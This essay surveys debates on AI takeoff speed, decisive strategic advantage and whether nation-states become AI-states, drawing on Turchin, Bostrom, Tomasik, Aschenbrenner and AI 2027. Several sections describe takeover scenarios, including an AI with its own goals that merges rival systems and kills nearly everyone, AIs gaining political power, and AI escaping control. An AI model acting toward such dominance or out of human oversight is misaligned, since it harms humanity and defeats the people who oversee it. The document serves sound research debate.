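# Nation-states becoming AI-states: takeoff speed, the merger of states and AI companies, and the number of great powers

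## What takeoff, AI-states and world orders mean

An AI-state is a nation-state in which advanced artificial intelligence (AI) does most of the governing, economic and military work, while the country keeps its laws, territory and people. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, suggested that nation-states might turn into AI-states, most probably if AI improves over years. Other writers expect AI to lead instead to one power that dominates the world, two that hold each other in check as the United States and the Soviet Union did, or many separate states and companies with nobody in charge.

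People who argue about AI takeoff and its effects on states use several of the same terms in conflicting ways, so some of their apparent disagreements about the future are disagreements about what a "slow" takeoff means.

### Takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Talking about takeoff presupposes that AI will get there. Turchin and colleagues assume it could happen this century, and note that not all AI researchers agree. A hard, or fast, takeoff lasts days to months, too short for rivals or institutions to respond. A soft, or slow, takeoff lasts years. Many actors advance during it, and governments and competitors can see what is happening and respond.

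"Soft" therefore describes both how long a takeoff lasts and how many actors go through it side by side. The two usually go together, because a slower takeoff gives ideas more time to spread through publication, trade, hiring and theft. Turchin and colleagues expect a slower takeoff to produce more AIs, though they add that the number also depends on how many teams are building them. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano puts the number of actors near the centre of the distinction between fast and slow takeoff. He describes the fast case as a breakthrough inside a small group and the slow case as an acceleration across the wider economy or a large firm.

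Authors also disagree about how long fast and slow takeoffs last. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) set many of the terms of the debate, used "fast" for minutes to days and "slow" for decades or centuries. He called months or years "moderate", according to a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count days, weeks or months as fast and years or decades as slow. Their division is more useful for a question about states because it separates a three-year takeoff, which leaves time for several budgets and probably an election, from a three-month takeoff, which may leave time for neither. Bostrom's "moderate" category includes both.

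Christiano has also offered a definition with no fixed duration. His *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018) calls a takeoff slow if the economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. World output has lately grown by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in a little under 25 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 percent. A slow takeoff therefore includes a period of extraordinary growth before explosive growth begins. The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval starts. Otherwise every takeoff would count as slow, because the economy also doubles over any four-year interval that contains a one-year doubling.

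Even a "slow" takeoff in this sense would not allow decades of calm adjustment. Four years falls inside Bostrom's moderate range, and Christiano expects weaker AI systems to have "radically transformed the world" before the most powerful ones exist. He reasons that a worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, and that a worse version of general AI would have almost as large an impact.

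Kokotajlo, who then wrote for AI Impacts, uses a looser formula he had heard from Christiano. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he assumes a future "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Historians often date Britain's Industrial Revolution from about 1760 to 1840. Those 80 years would become eight years at 10x speed and less than ten months at 100x. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call the faster end of this range a hard takeoff, although Kokotajlo calls it soft.

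Tom Davidson measures takeoff from an earlier starting point than the others. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he defines it as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Assuming general AI arrives by 2100, he gave about even odds that this would take less than three years, and a one in four chance that it would take less than one. He described these probabilities as "not robust".

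Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of research notes, describes a mixed case in which the world changes gradually until AI is nearly as capable as people, and then very suddenly. The page quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who thinks a fast takeoff would probably begin in a world "already far up the slope" of a slow one. Such a takeoff could be slow by Christiano's economic measure but fast by Bostrom's measure of elapsed time. The claim that a slow takeoff prevents domination is therefore ambiguous unless the person making it says which measure they mean.

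### Dominance and the number of powers

An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead is large enough to let it dominate the whole world, whether or not it chooses to. Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, quotes Bostrom's description of advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Sotala points out that the holder doesn't need to be ahead in everything, because a modest edge in one kind of attack could be enough if nobody has a defence against it.

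The United States may have come close to a decisive lead between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs. Readers debated this in the comments under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of a reading guide to Bostrom's book. One suggested that an early attack on Soviet cities, with more bombs following quickly, could have given the United States control of the world. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Neither could prove the point, which is a difficulty with the concept, because whether a lead is decisive depends on how the other side would hold up in a war that may never happen.

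Successful use of such an advantage could produce a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom adds that it may contain a great variety of independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. Parliaments and courts could therefore keep operating under a singleton.

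In international relations, the polarity of a world order is the number of leading powers in it. A unipolar order has one, as in the decade after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, when no country could match the United States. A bipolar order has two, and the Cold War is the usual example. A multipolar order has three or more, as in Europe in 1910, when the great powers were Britain, France, Germany, Russia and Austria-Hungary. Kokotajlo thinks that any one of them could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not been there to resist.

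A world can be unipolar without being a singleton. In 1995 the United States could not set Russia's taxes or redraw China's borders, so it fell well short of Bostrom's second condition. A world with many powers can also act as a singleton for some purposes. Turchin and colleagues describe a "Multipolar Singleton", in which many AIs with different goals coordinate the world through constant negotiation and trade, and jointly police any AI that tries to grow without limit.

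### What a state consists of

In international law, the *Montevideo Convention on Rights and Duties of States* (1933) requires a state to have a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. These criteria test whether a state exists, but they are a weak test of whether it has kept its institutions, because a country whose ministers sign whatever an AI system gives them would still qualify as a state.

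Turchin and co-authors' AI-states keep "most of their legislation, structure, values, people, and territories". To check a claim like that, it helps to break the state into parts and ask of each one what it can still do:

- The legislature can change the rules that the government's AI systems follow, and can refuse them money.
- Courts can hear a complaint about a decision that an AI system made, and the agency concerned obeys the ruling.
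- Civil servants understand enough of the work to correct it, and answer to ministers for the result.
- The army, including any autonomous weapons, takes orders from the commander whom the constitution names.
- The treasury can tax the activity that produces most of the country's income, even if a few AI companies come to produce it.
- The government's decisions hold throughout its territory, data centres included.
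- Citizens keep their rights and can vote a government out.

A state could keep some of these and lose others. It could also keep all seven in form but not in substance. The Roman Senate kept its rank and ceremony and went on meeting for centuries under the emperors, though it had lost most of its power. An observer who checked only whether it still met would have concluded that Rome's institutions had survived. "Values" are even harder to check, because there is no office to look at.

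### Four questions with separate answers

The view that nation-states will become AI-states combines answers to four questions: how fast takeoff is, how many powers remain after it, whether states or companies hold the AI, and whether institutions continue. Two speeds, three kinds of polarity, two kinds of holder and two outcomes for institutions give 24 combinations. The AI-state view covers two of them, in which takeoff is soft, states are in control, institutions stay intact, and the world is either bipolar or multipolar. Some of the other 22 are far-fetched, but none is contradictory, so each link between one answer and another needs its own argument.

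As of late 2026, private companies in the United States build and hold the most capable AI models, and Chinese developers are some months behind. But Grace, following Bostrom, distinguishes the group that works on an AI project from the group that decides what happens to it, and the second group could be a government. Grace also notes that copies of one AI might together outperform all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different customers would be using them for different ends. She regards this dispersed control as the usual course for a new technology.

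Takeoff speed does not by itself determine the number of great powers, although this is the link people most often treat as automatic. Suppose a leader and a follower climb the same curve, on which ability doubles every *d* weeks, and the follower is *L* weeks behind. The leader is then 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable. If ability doubles once a year, a three-month lead makes the leader about 19 percent more capable. If it doubles every week, the same lead makes the leader roughly 8,000 times as capable. The gap in ability depends on both the speed and the lead in time, so knowing only that a takeoff is slow is not enough to determine the gap.

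Kokotajlo describes a soft takeoff that ends with one power. He claims that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the entire world as it was 30 years earlier. One of his examples is that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If history ran 10 to 100 times faster, those 30 years would shrink to between three years and about four months, which is an ordinary lead for a technology project. In Grace's guide, the historical gap between leading projects and their followers is a few months to a few years.

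On Kokotajlo's account, the leader could use everything that others publish and keep its own discoveries secret, so it would not have to out-invent the rest of the world combined. He put the chance that a single project gains the ability to take over at 30 percent or more, even in this soft takeoff. His later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* concedes that one of the original post's key arguments was "importantly flawed" and offers a revised version, so the 30 percent deserves little weight. There is still no contradiction in years of visible, widely shared progress ending with one dominant power.

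Conversely, a hard takeoff could leave many powers. Turchin and colleagues argue that with enough independent projects, several could take off at the same time, citing near-ties in the history of invention. Two inventors filed telephone patent applications within three hours of each other on 14 February 1876, and a margin of three days decided the 1969 race between the Soviet Union and the United States to bring back material from the Moon.

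If ability doubles every week, a three-hour lead makes a project about 1 percent more capable than its rival and a three-day lead about 35 percent, and rivals that close might still balance each other. A four-week lead makes it 16 times as capable. Bostrom argues, in the chapter that Grace summarises, that if takeoff accelerates, a project that starts just behind the leader may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. Since real projects have tended to trail by months, a hard takeoff with many survivors would need either an unusual coincidence or followers who copy the leader's work within days.

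## The view that states absorb AI gradually and keep their institutions

Turchin and colleagues describe the AI-state in four sentences of a long survey of ways to stop AI from causing a global catastrophe. Most of the reasons for expecting AI-states therefore have to come from elsewhere in the survey, and they give no reasons for some steps.

The survey distinguishes between local and global solutions. A local solution makes one AI safe, for example by giving it good goals or confining it to an isolated computer. A global solution makes every AI on Earth safe. A company with only a local solution could make its own AI perfectly safe and still be harmed by an AI that somebody else built. Turchin and colleagues think that global solutions all depend mainly on how many advanced AIs eventually exist.

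### Four groups of global solutions

The "no AI" group contains bans, deliberate delays and the destruction of equipment. For instance, governments could close the world's chip factories, which numbered around 200 at the time. Turchin and colleagues reject these options because they think that only a powerful world government could enforce a ban, that giving up the benefits of AI would be unethical, and that the pressure to build it is too strong.

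In the "one AI" group, the first superintelligent AI prevents anyone from building another, perhaps by conquest or commercial success. Alternatively, countries might jointly build an "AI Nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than people that watches the world for dangerous AI but doesn't improve itself. Conquest is risky because an AI built in the United States would have to stop a Chinese one, which could amount to an act of war. A country that saw this coming might launch a nuclear strike first.

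The "many AIs" group relies on AIs balancing one another. If there are many AIs, their combined intelligence may exceed that of any one that goes wrong, so together they can police it. They would also have different goals, so a mistake in one AI's goals would not decide everybody's future.

The last group makes humans part of the AI system. It includes people with brain implants, digital copies of human brains (uploads), companies whose staff and AI work as one system, and AI-states. An AI-state belongs here because its citizens and officials are part of the system that becomes superintelligent, rather than outside supervisors. Turchin and colleagues argue that an AI built around a human mind has no separate goals to align with that person's, since there is only one agent. They add that the person's goals might still conflict with everybody else's. The argument is weaker for a state, which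 contains millions of people who disagree, and a dictatorship can already produce the conflict they describe.

Nation-states also appear in the "many AIs" group, as the origin of "AI-sovereigns", superintelligent AIs that answer to no higher authority. These would arise through "very slow takeoff and integration with governments". AI-sovereigns and AI-states differ in how much of the original state survives, although the two categories seem to describe the same development, one by the number of powers and the other by what they consist of. An AI-state that grew out of France would still be recognisably France, while an AI-sovereign might keep only the territory. Turchin and colleagues don't explain what would lead to one outcome rather than the other.

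They rank "Better now" among the acceptable outcomes. In it, civilisation keeps almost its present form while AI cures diseases and makes people richer, which is close to what an AI-state promises. But they expect this outcome to involve a type of AI Nanny, which they say may need a world government.

### How many AIs, and how many states

Turchin and colleagues link a slower takeoff to a larger number of AIs, partly because of the shape of the curve of AI progress. They think the number also depends on whether there is an upper limit to how intelligent a single system can become. They cite the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who has argued that a self-improving AI might progress logarithmically rather than exponentially, so that each gain takes longer than the last.

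On a logarithmic curve, followers narrow the gap without speeding up. Suppose ability equals the natural logarithm of the number of years since a project started, and a follower starts one year late. The follower trails by 0.69 units in the leader's second year and by 0.11 in its tenth. With exponential growth, the follower would trail by the same ratio forever, and by a growing number of units. Several powers are therefore much more likely to survive a takeoff that slows down than one that is merely slow.

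The survey describes several possible populations of superintelligent AIs:

- Two AI-sovereigns form a "semi-stable" pair like the Cold War rivals, with a tight arms race and the threat of mutual destruction.
- Several to dozens of AI-sovereigns coexist much as countries do now. They may have grown out of nation-states or out of large companies.
- Thousands to billions of AIs deal with one another roughly as individual people do, and none is far above human level.
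- AIs become too numerous to count and form a kind of medium, like a market or the internet, which nobody in particular directs.

AI-states fit only the two smaller populations. In *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, an earlier draft of the survey, Turchin and Denkenberger foresaw only a bipolar world. The published text, with Green as a third author, adds "or a multipolar world". Neither version gives a reason. The draft ended with a worry that combining AI with national defence would produce an AI cold war and then a hot one. The published conclusion leaves this out, and it is hard to tell whether the omission reflects less worry or just a rewritten ending.

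Both versions list being better at defence than at attack as a condition for several AI-sovereigns to coexist, but neither gives an argument for it. If attack is easier, several sovereigns could soon become one or two, however long the takeoff lasted.

The number of superintelligent AIs can also differ from the number of AI-states. Turchin and colleagues estimate that about 100 teams were working on AI, with around ten large companies doing most of the research. They name three of these companies, Google, Facebook and OpenAI, all American. If ten superintelligent AIs were all in one country, there could still be only one AI-state. For a slow takeoff to produce several great powers, the technology has to spread between countries as well as between companies.

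Turchin and colleagues cite a model of AI races by Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, in which the overall risk rises with the number of competing teams. The more projects there are, the more likely it is that at least one is careless.

### Self-improving organisations

States might acquire what Turchin and colleagues call self-improving organisations, which are companies that use AI to improve both their AI and their own workings. Such a company might use its AI to design better chips, train the next model on those chips, and use that model to reorganise its research. The resulting superintelligence would be a property of the whole organisation, including its employees, owners and computers, rather than of any single program. Turchin and Denkenberger describe improvement at many levels, "from building custom hardware to corporate culture", and give Google's parent company Alphabet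 and Elon Musk's businesses as the best examples.

Turchin and colleagues think gradual acceleration by several of these organisations is the most plausible route to "a mild form of superintelligence". On this account, companies do the inventing and states come in later as buyers. The published paper says "we could expect a merger", perhaps through acquisition by states. The draft said "should expect", so Turchin and colleagues seem to have become less confident about a merger.

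The paper also leaves AI-states out of the five approaches it judges safest to extend to the whole world, which include self-improving organisations and selling AI safety as a service. It therefore presents the AI-state as something that might happen, without recommending it or ranking it against the alternatives.

A state also takes over a company's AI in the "one AI" part of the survey, but there it becomes the one dominant power. The United States or China might gain a decisive strategic advantage through a secret project, or "by seizing the archives and work of a large private company", and then combine the AI with the nuclear weapons, money and secret intelligence it already has. Whether such a takeover leads to an AI-state among equals or to one dominant power depends on what rival states have at the time. Evidence that governments are buying into AI companies would fit both views equally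 well.

### The argument as a chain

Put together, the scattered pieces make an argument with five steps:

1. Takeoff lasts years.
2. States therefore have time to adapt.
3. Several states therefore survive as powers.
4. Those states acquire the self-improving organisations.
5. Their institutions continue.

Turchin and colleagues never set the argument out like this, and the "therefores" linking its steps are a reconstruction. With five steps, each needs to be very likely. If each had an 80 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, all five would hold only about a third of the time.

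Proponents of this view mostly treat a soft takeoff as a condition, saying that AI-states are most probable if it happens. Elsewhere they list the speed of AI progress among the "unknown variables". They give some support for a soft takeoff by citing Christiano's work and by judging that gradual acceleration is the most plausible route in the current period, but they don't make their own argument that takeoff must be slow.

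The paper asserts without argument that states would use the time to adapt. It mentions integration with governments but doesn't describe how a ministry, court or army would change, or how long that would take. In contrast, Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says the world may have to meet its challenges on a timescale "far shorter than what human institutions are designed for", with no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error. A government could adapt by letting AI make decisions faster, but it would then be dropping the deliberation that its institutions exist to provide. This makes the argument's last step harder to defend.

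The claim that several powers would survive is the best-supported step in this view. The shape of the curve and the number of teams both support it. Turchin and colleagues also argue that AI teams that share their data and results would advance together, so none could gain a strategic advantage over the others. More recently, *Against Racing to AGI* has questioned whether winning a race to general AI would let the winner completely dominate the losers. If it would not, several powers could survive even if one country pulls ahead.

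But a government that has just acquired its country's best AI company has obvious reasons to stop it from sharing its research. Turchin and colleagues themselves mention that German scientists stopped publishing on uranium in 1939. If states stop their companies from publishing, the acquisitions will end the sharing that helped keep the powers level.

Only one sentence supports the acquisition itself, and it is hedged with "perhaps". The survey also allows for AI-sovereigns that grow out of large companies, so it clearly doesn't treat states as bound to win. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, lends some outside support, seeing "a decent chance" that governments will be the first to build general AI. States would then have AI without needing a merger.

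The claim that institutions continue has the least support. The paper assumes that the world's social and political structure will be about the same as now "at the moment of [superhuman AI's] creation". That assumption covers the years before superhuman AI exists, but the AI-state is a claim about the years after. An anonymous peer reviewer objected that the manuscript took for granted that "our current geo-political structures will essentially remain in place", and suggested that more fundamental social shifts couldn't be ruled out. Turchin and colleagues replied that they had now made the assumption explicit. That was a fair response to a request for clarity, but it gave no reason to believe the assumption.

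### The second transition

Turchin and colleagues see a serious danger in every arrangement that makes people part of an AI system. A more powerful AI could appear inside the system and no longer need humans. They call this the "second transition", a term they take from Bostrom.

An ordinary upgrade could end the human work that makes an AI-state partly human. A finance ministry might, for example, use AI to draft its budget and have officials correct the drafts. A later model could draft the budget, check it and negotiate it with the models in other ministries before an official has read the first page. The officials would then only slow the process down, and the ministry might dismiss them or keep them for show.

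The proposed remedy is an "AI police" that prevents the stronger AI from emerging. It would have to recognise and stop a system more capable than any before it, and a police force strong enough to do that may itself be an AI that no longer needs people. Turchin and colleagues' best answer is that many AIs acting together can outmatch any single one. That works only while no AI improves much faster than the rest, so the remedy depends on the same gradual takeoff as the original argument.

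AI is harder to police across borders. An AI-state can restrain the systems in its own data centres, but a rival that doesn't restrain its own may get the stronger AI first. The survey describes a future in which AIs control and balance each other through "ubiquitous transparency", but that transparency would be hard to get from competing armies.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom himself uses "second transition" for a different danger, a further technological leap in a world that already has several superintelligent systems. The leap is large enough to give one of them a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to form a singleton. An AI-state could therefore lose its people in the transition that Turchin and colleagues fear, or its independence in the one Bostrom describes.

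Bostrom also thinks that if uploads arrive before other kinds of advanced AI, humanity will face two risky transitions instead of one. The researcher Brian Tomasik disputes this in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, arguing that AI will arrive in stages. If uploads are already as fast and capable as the first stage of AI, that stage poses no great risk to them, though it would have posed one to ordinary humans. Similarly, a government that already runs on AI may cope better with the next AI than a government of unaided people would. This would help the state survive as a power, but it would do little for the officials the state no longer needs.

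### Tomasik's case for a takeoff across whole societies

Tomasik wrote much of that essay in 2014, and it contains a fuller argument for a slow takeoff than the 2019 paper does. He expects AI to transform society as a whole, continuously, instead of making one project suddenly superintelligent. He argues that advances in AI have nearly always come in small steps, and that the supply of computing power limits how quickly even a brilliant idea can produce results. To lead in everything, a project would also need specialists in a great many fields, so a small group would have to become a large one.

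Tomasik also borrows an argument from the engineer J. Storrs Hall that an AI trying to become a world superpower on its own would have to outgrow an economy of seven billion people. It would do better to specialise and trade, as most people and companies do. Half-finished versions of general AI would be worth money too, so they would spread long before anyone completed a full version. By then other groups, including governments, would have tools almost as good. Tomasik gives the example of a military planning AI that helps people respond to another AI that has escaped control.

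One objection to this view is that progress accelerates once AI can improve itself. Tomasik models this with two equations. While humans do the work of improving AI, its intelligence *I* grows at a constant rate, d*I*/d*t* = *c*. When AI does the work, the rate is proportional to its current intelligence, d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, so growth is exponential.

Tomasik replies that the constants matter. If intelligence starts at 1, humans add 1 unit a year and self-improvement adds 5 percent a year, the yearly gain from self-improvement takes about 60 years to overtake the human one. If self-improvement adds 100 percent a year, it overtakes at once. He also doubts the second equation, since problems may get harder as systems get better. He concedes that the speed of digital minds is a better argument for a fast takeoff, but adds that any rich and technically advanced group not far behind the leader would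 have the same advantage.

AI has advanced far faster than he predicted. His median estimate put human-level AI about 90 years away, and in one of his scenarios digital assistants match human ones only in 2065. His argument about how advances spread doesn't depend on those dates, but small steps can add up to a fast takeoff if they follow each other quickly enough.

The part of Tomasik's essay most useful to the AI-state view describes the United States during and after the Second World War as "a kind of recursively self-improving superintelligence", because it used its resources to become better at producing resources. It gained enormous military, economic and cultural influence without destroying or annexing everyone else. This is a good example of a whole nation improving itself while its constitution stayed in force, but a poorer guide to AI-states, because people still did all the improving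 and no second transition was possible.

Tomasik doesn't believe the balance would last. In a slow takeoff, he writes, many systems of similar ability might maintain a balance of power "at least for a while", but he finds a singleton plausible in the long run. Human kings always had to fear their servants, but a computer can reprogram its servants to want to obey, so a central authority that gained power would be unlikely to lose it to rebellion. He also thinks competition is less stable than a singleton, whether the singleton comes from conquest or from a lasting agreement between rivals.

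He does not think a slow takeoff would keep people in charge either. Machines might become valuable trading partners, then put humans out of business, and gradually acquire political influence to match their wealth, without seizing power in any single year.

In one of Tomasik's invented scenarios, states build up their militaries slowly and control the AI throughout. China defeats the United States in a war in 2085, and other countries reluctantly join its sphere. By 2100 the world moves too fast for humans to take part, and the military AIs look after them out of "filial piety". Tomasik expects most of this to be wrong, but the story is consistent. In it, the Chinese state and some of its values survive after humans stop running it.

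## The view that a fast takeoff leaves one power dominant

Several great powers can remain after a takeoff only if none of them gets far enough ahead to control the others. Writers who expect a single winner think a fast takeoff would give the leader a chance to gain that much of a lead.

The argument goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The argument does not establish how many such machines there would be.

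*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives a reason to expect that the first AI to sustain its own improvement would matter most. It compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, the process dies out. If the average is 1.0006, the process grows without outside help. After 10,000 rounds, the first process has shrunk to about a four-hundredth of its original size and the second has grown about 400-fold. Two projects of almost equal ability could therefore have very different futures if only one has crossed the threshold of 1.

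Bostrom's *Superintelligence* argues that the outcome depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the leader's lead over its nearest rival. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks and the nearest rival is months behind, the leader finishes before the rival starts. If it lasts decades, several projects probably go through it at the same time. Takeoffs of months or a few years could produce either outcome.

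Bostrom also gave a reason to expect AI progress to accelerate. He modeled the speed of improvement as the skilled effort put into improving a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement, which he called recalcitrance. Once AI does most of this work, each improvement adds to the effort available for the next. Turchin and Denkenberger write in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* that Bostrom expects recalcitrance to fall too, so the leader's advantage keeps growing.

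A country that could dominate the world might still choose not to, as the United States arguably did after 1945. Bostrom thinks an AI might show less restraint. Governments fear heavy losses, disagree internally and value each further gain less than the last, and an AI might have none of these limits.

### The arithmetic of a lead

The formula 2^(*L*/*d*) quantifies Bostrom's comparison by giving the ratio of the leader's capability to its rival's, where *L* is the lead in time and *d* is the time in which capability doubles. A six-month lead makes the leader 64 times as capable if capability doubles every month, but only about 1.4 times as capable if it doubles every year. Being ten times as capable requires a lead of about 3.3 doublings, which is 3.3 months in the fast case and 3.3 years in the slow one.

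If improvement gets easier as it goes on, *d* shrinks and the gap widens. In a simple model, capability is proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*), where *T* is the date when the curve becomes vertical. One month before *T*, the leader is seven times as capable as a follower six months behind, and one day before *T*, it is about 180 times as capable. No real system could follow this curve to the end, but it shows why a small lead worries people who expect acceleration.

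The formula also holds *L* constant, but real leads change and depend partly on how many projects there are. Turchin and Denkenberger estimate that if 1,000 teams were due to succeed at random times within one year, the first would beat the second by around eight hours. They add that most existing teams aren't trying to build general AI. With ten serious teams, the average gap would be about 33 days, enough for roughly a twofold advantage if capability doubles monthly. Followers can also catch up by copying, as the Soviet Union did when the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed it the secrets of the American atomic bomb. A team that learns that a rival's AI has begun to improve itself might let its own AI do the same before it is ready.

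Even a constant lead is useful only temporarily. A follower six months behind will reach the leader's present level in six months, and if progress then levels off, the two will end up equal. The leader has to turn its capability into power before that happens, and being 64 times as capable, by whatever measure, does not give a country 64 times as many ships or missiles.

### Aschenbrenner's decisive military advantage

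Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a country could quickly turn a lead in AI into power over other countries. His essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicts that countries with superintelligence will have "complete dominance" over those without it. He wants the United States to build superintelligence first and expects its government to end up running the project.

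Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, and the American-led coalition had roughly equal numbers at best. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided weapons, sensors and tank sights, all of which the Iraqis could understand.

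He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal speed, a lead of two or three years would amount to 20 to 30 years of technology, about the gap between the two sides in the Gulf War. But a six-month lead would amount to only five years. For short leads, he argues instead that in a rapid intelligence explosion, a few months could separate AI of roughly human ability from AI that can disable a rival's forces by hacking.

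Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would defeat those too: better sensors could find the quietest submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that remained. This is the weakest part of his case, because the attack would have to work almost perfectly the first time. He cites an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which defences reportedly stopped 99 percent. At that rate, three of 300 nuclear missiles would get through, and each could destroy a city.

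### The *AI 2027* scenario

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, follows a fast takeoff month by month. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates coding in early 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. China is only a few months behind because it has stolen one of OpenBrain's models.

The scenario uses a multiplier for how many times faster AI research goes with AI's help than with humans alone. The multiplier is 4 when AI automates coding, 25 when it matches the best human researchers across AI research, and 250 when it is far better than they are. Two months of work produce about four years of ordinary progress at a multiplier of 25, and more than 40 years at 250. This is progress in AI research rather than weapons development, but it shows how a lead of a few months could matter as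 much as the decades in Aschenbrenner's example.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote two endings. In the one they consider more likely, OpenBrain keeps racing despite signs that its AI has goals of its own. The American and Chinese AIs arrange a deal between their countries and merge into a single system, which later kills nearly everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and makes its AI safe, and a small committee of company leaders and government officials ends up with power over the world's future. The American AI then gives the weaker Chinese AI resources in space in exchange for its cooperation.

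Neither ending leaves an ordinary nation-state in charge of the world, and power can be concentrated in one place without one country having won. In episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland said that the number of AIs may matter less than who controls them when the decisive choices are made. That could be one government, two governments, or a government and a company together. He also described the merged system as technically one AI that might function as if it were two.

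The AI in the racing ending is superintelligent by the end of 2027 but waits until 2030 to attack. Lifland explained that it first needs robots, factories and power plants to survive without people. The scenario therefore allows two years to turn intelligence into physical power. Lifland still places the point of no return at the end of 2027, because by then nobody can take back control.

Kokotajlo and Lifland have revised their forecasts several times since. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than their earlier model had. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In a further 2026 update, the project estimated that real-world progress is at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

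The single-winner argument depends less on the date than on how long takeoff lasts after AI automates coding. With Kokotajlo's settings, the AI Futures Project model reaches superintelligence about a year after that point. Using Lifland's setting for how quickly AI improves at choosing promising research, and leaving the rest unchanged, extends this to 1.75 years. The 2026 update also makes very fast takeoffs less likely, because the model now includes the time needed to train a new AI with each improvement in software. The forecast is still that takeoff will probably last a year or two, but small changes in a setting that researchers have barely measured could make it much longer.

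The same update puts China about seven months behind, while another version, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), puts it about four months behind and suggests the real gap may be larger. If capability doubled every month, a four-month lead would make the leader 16 times as capable, and a seven-month lead 128 times. Nobody can yet measure leads accurately enough to say which multiple would apply.

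### Why rivals might act first

A country that expects to lose everything has a reason to attack while it still can. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that any credible attempt to build an AI that could take over the world would be a military provocation, even if a private company made it. Rivals might attack the project's data centres, chip factories or scientists with cyberweapons or even nuclear weapons. They think the danger comes mainly from countries that are weaker in AI, and name Russia and, to a lesser extent, China. The project's leaders could foresee this and work in secret, but secrecy might keep outsiders from checking that the AI is safe.

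In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) develop this objection into a critique of the whole case for racing. They accept two of its premises for the sake of argument: the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that a country that believes these premises shouldn't race.

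If superintelligence can cancel a nuclear deterrent, a rival's project threatens a country's survival before it is finished. A limited strike on data centres may then look less dangerous than letting the project succeed. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leading country to avoid this risk:

- Its rivals don't understand what superintelligence would mean. But then they aren't racing, and the leader has no race to win.
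- It hides how far it has got. This is unlikely to work, because the project would need enormous data centres, a great deal of electricity and many staff, some of whom might talk.
- Its rivals think they might win. The race is then so close that nobody can afford to slow down for safety.

A country that escapes attack still has to keep control of the AI. Its advantage would have to appear quickly, since rivals could match or interrupt a gradual one, although Kokotajlo thinks even a soft takeoff could produce a decisive lead. But a sudden jump in ability leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the AI. If the AI does obey, whoever commands it has the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an American victory could end the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

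They model the choice as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers mutual restraint but would rather race than be the only one to hold back. Their illustrative payoffs for one country are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---:|---:|
| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. This is why Katzke and Futerman think even inspections that are far from perfect could support an agreement.

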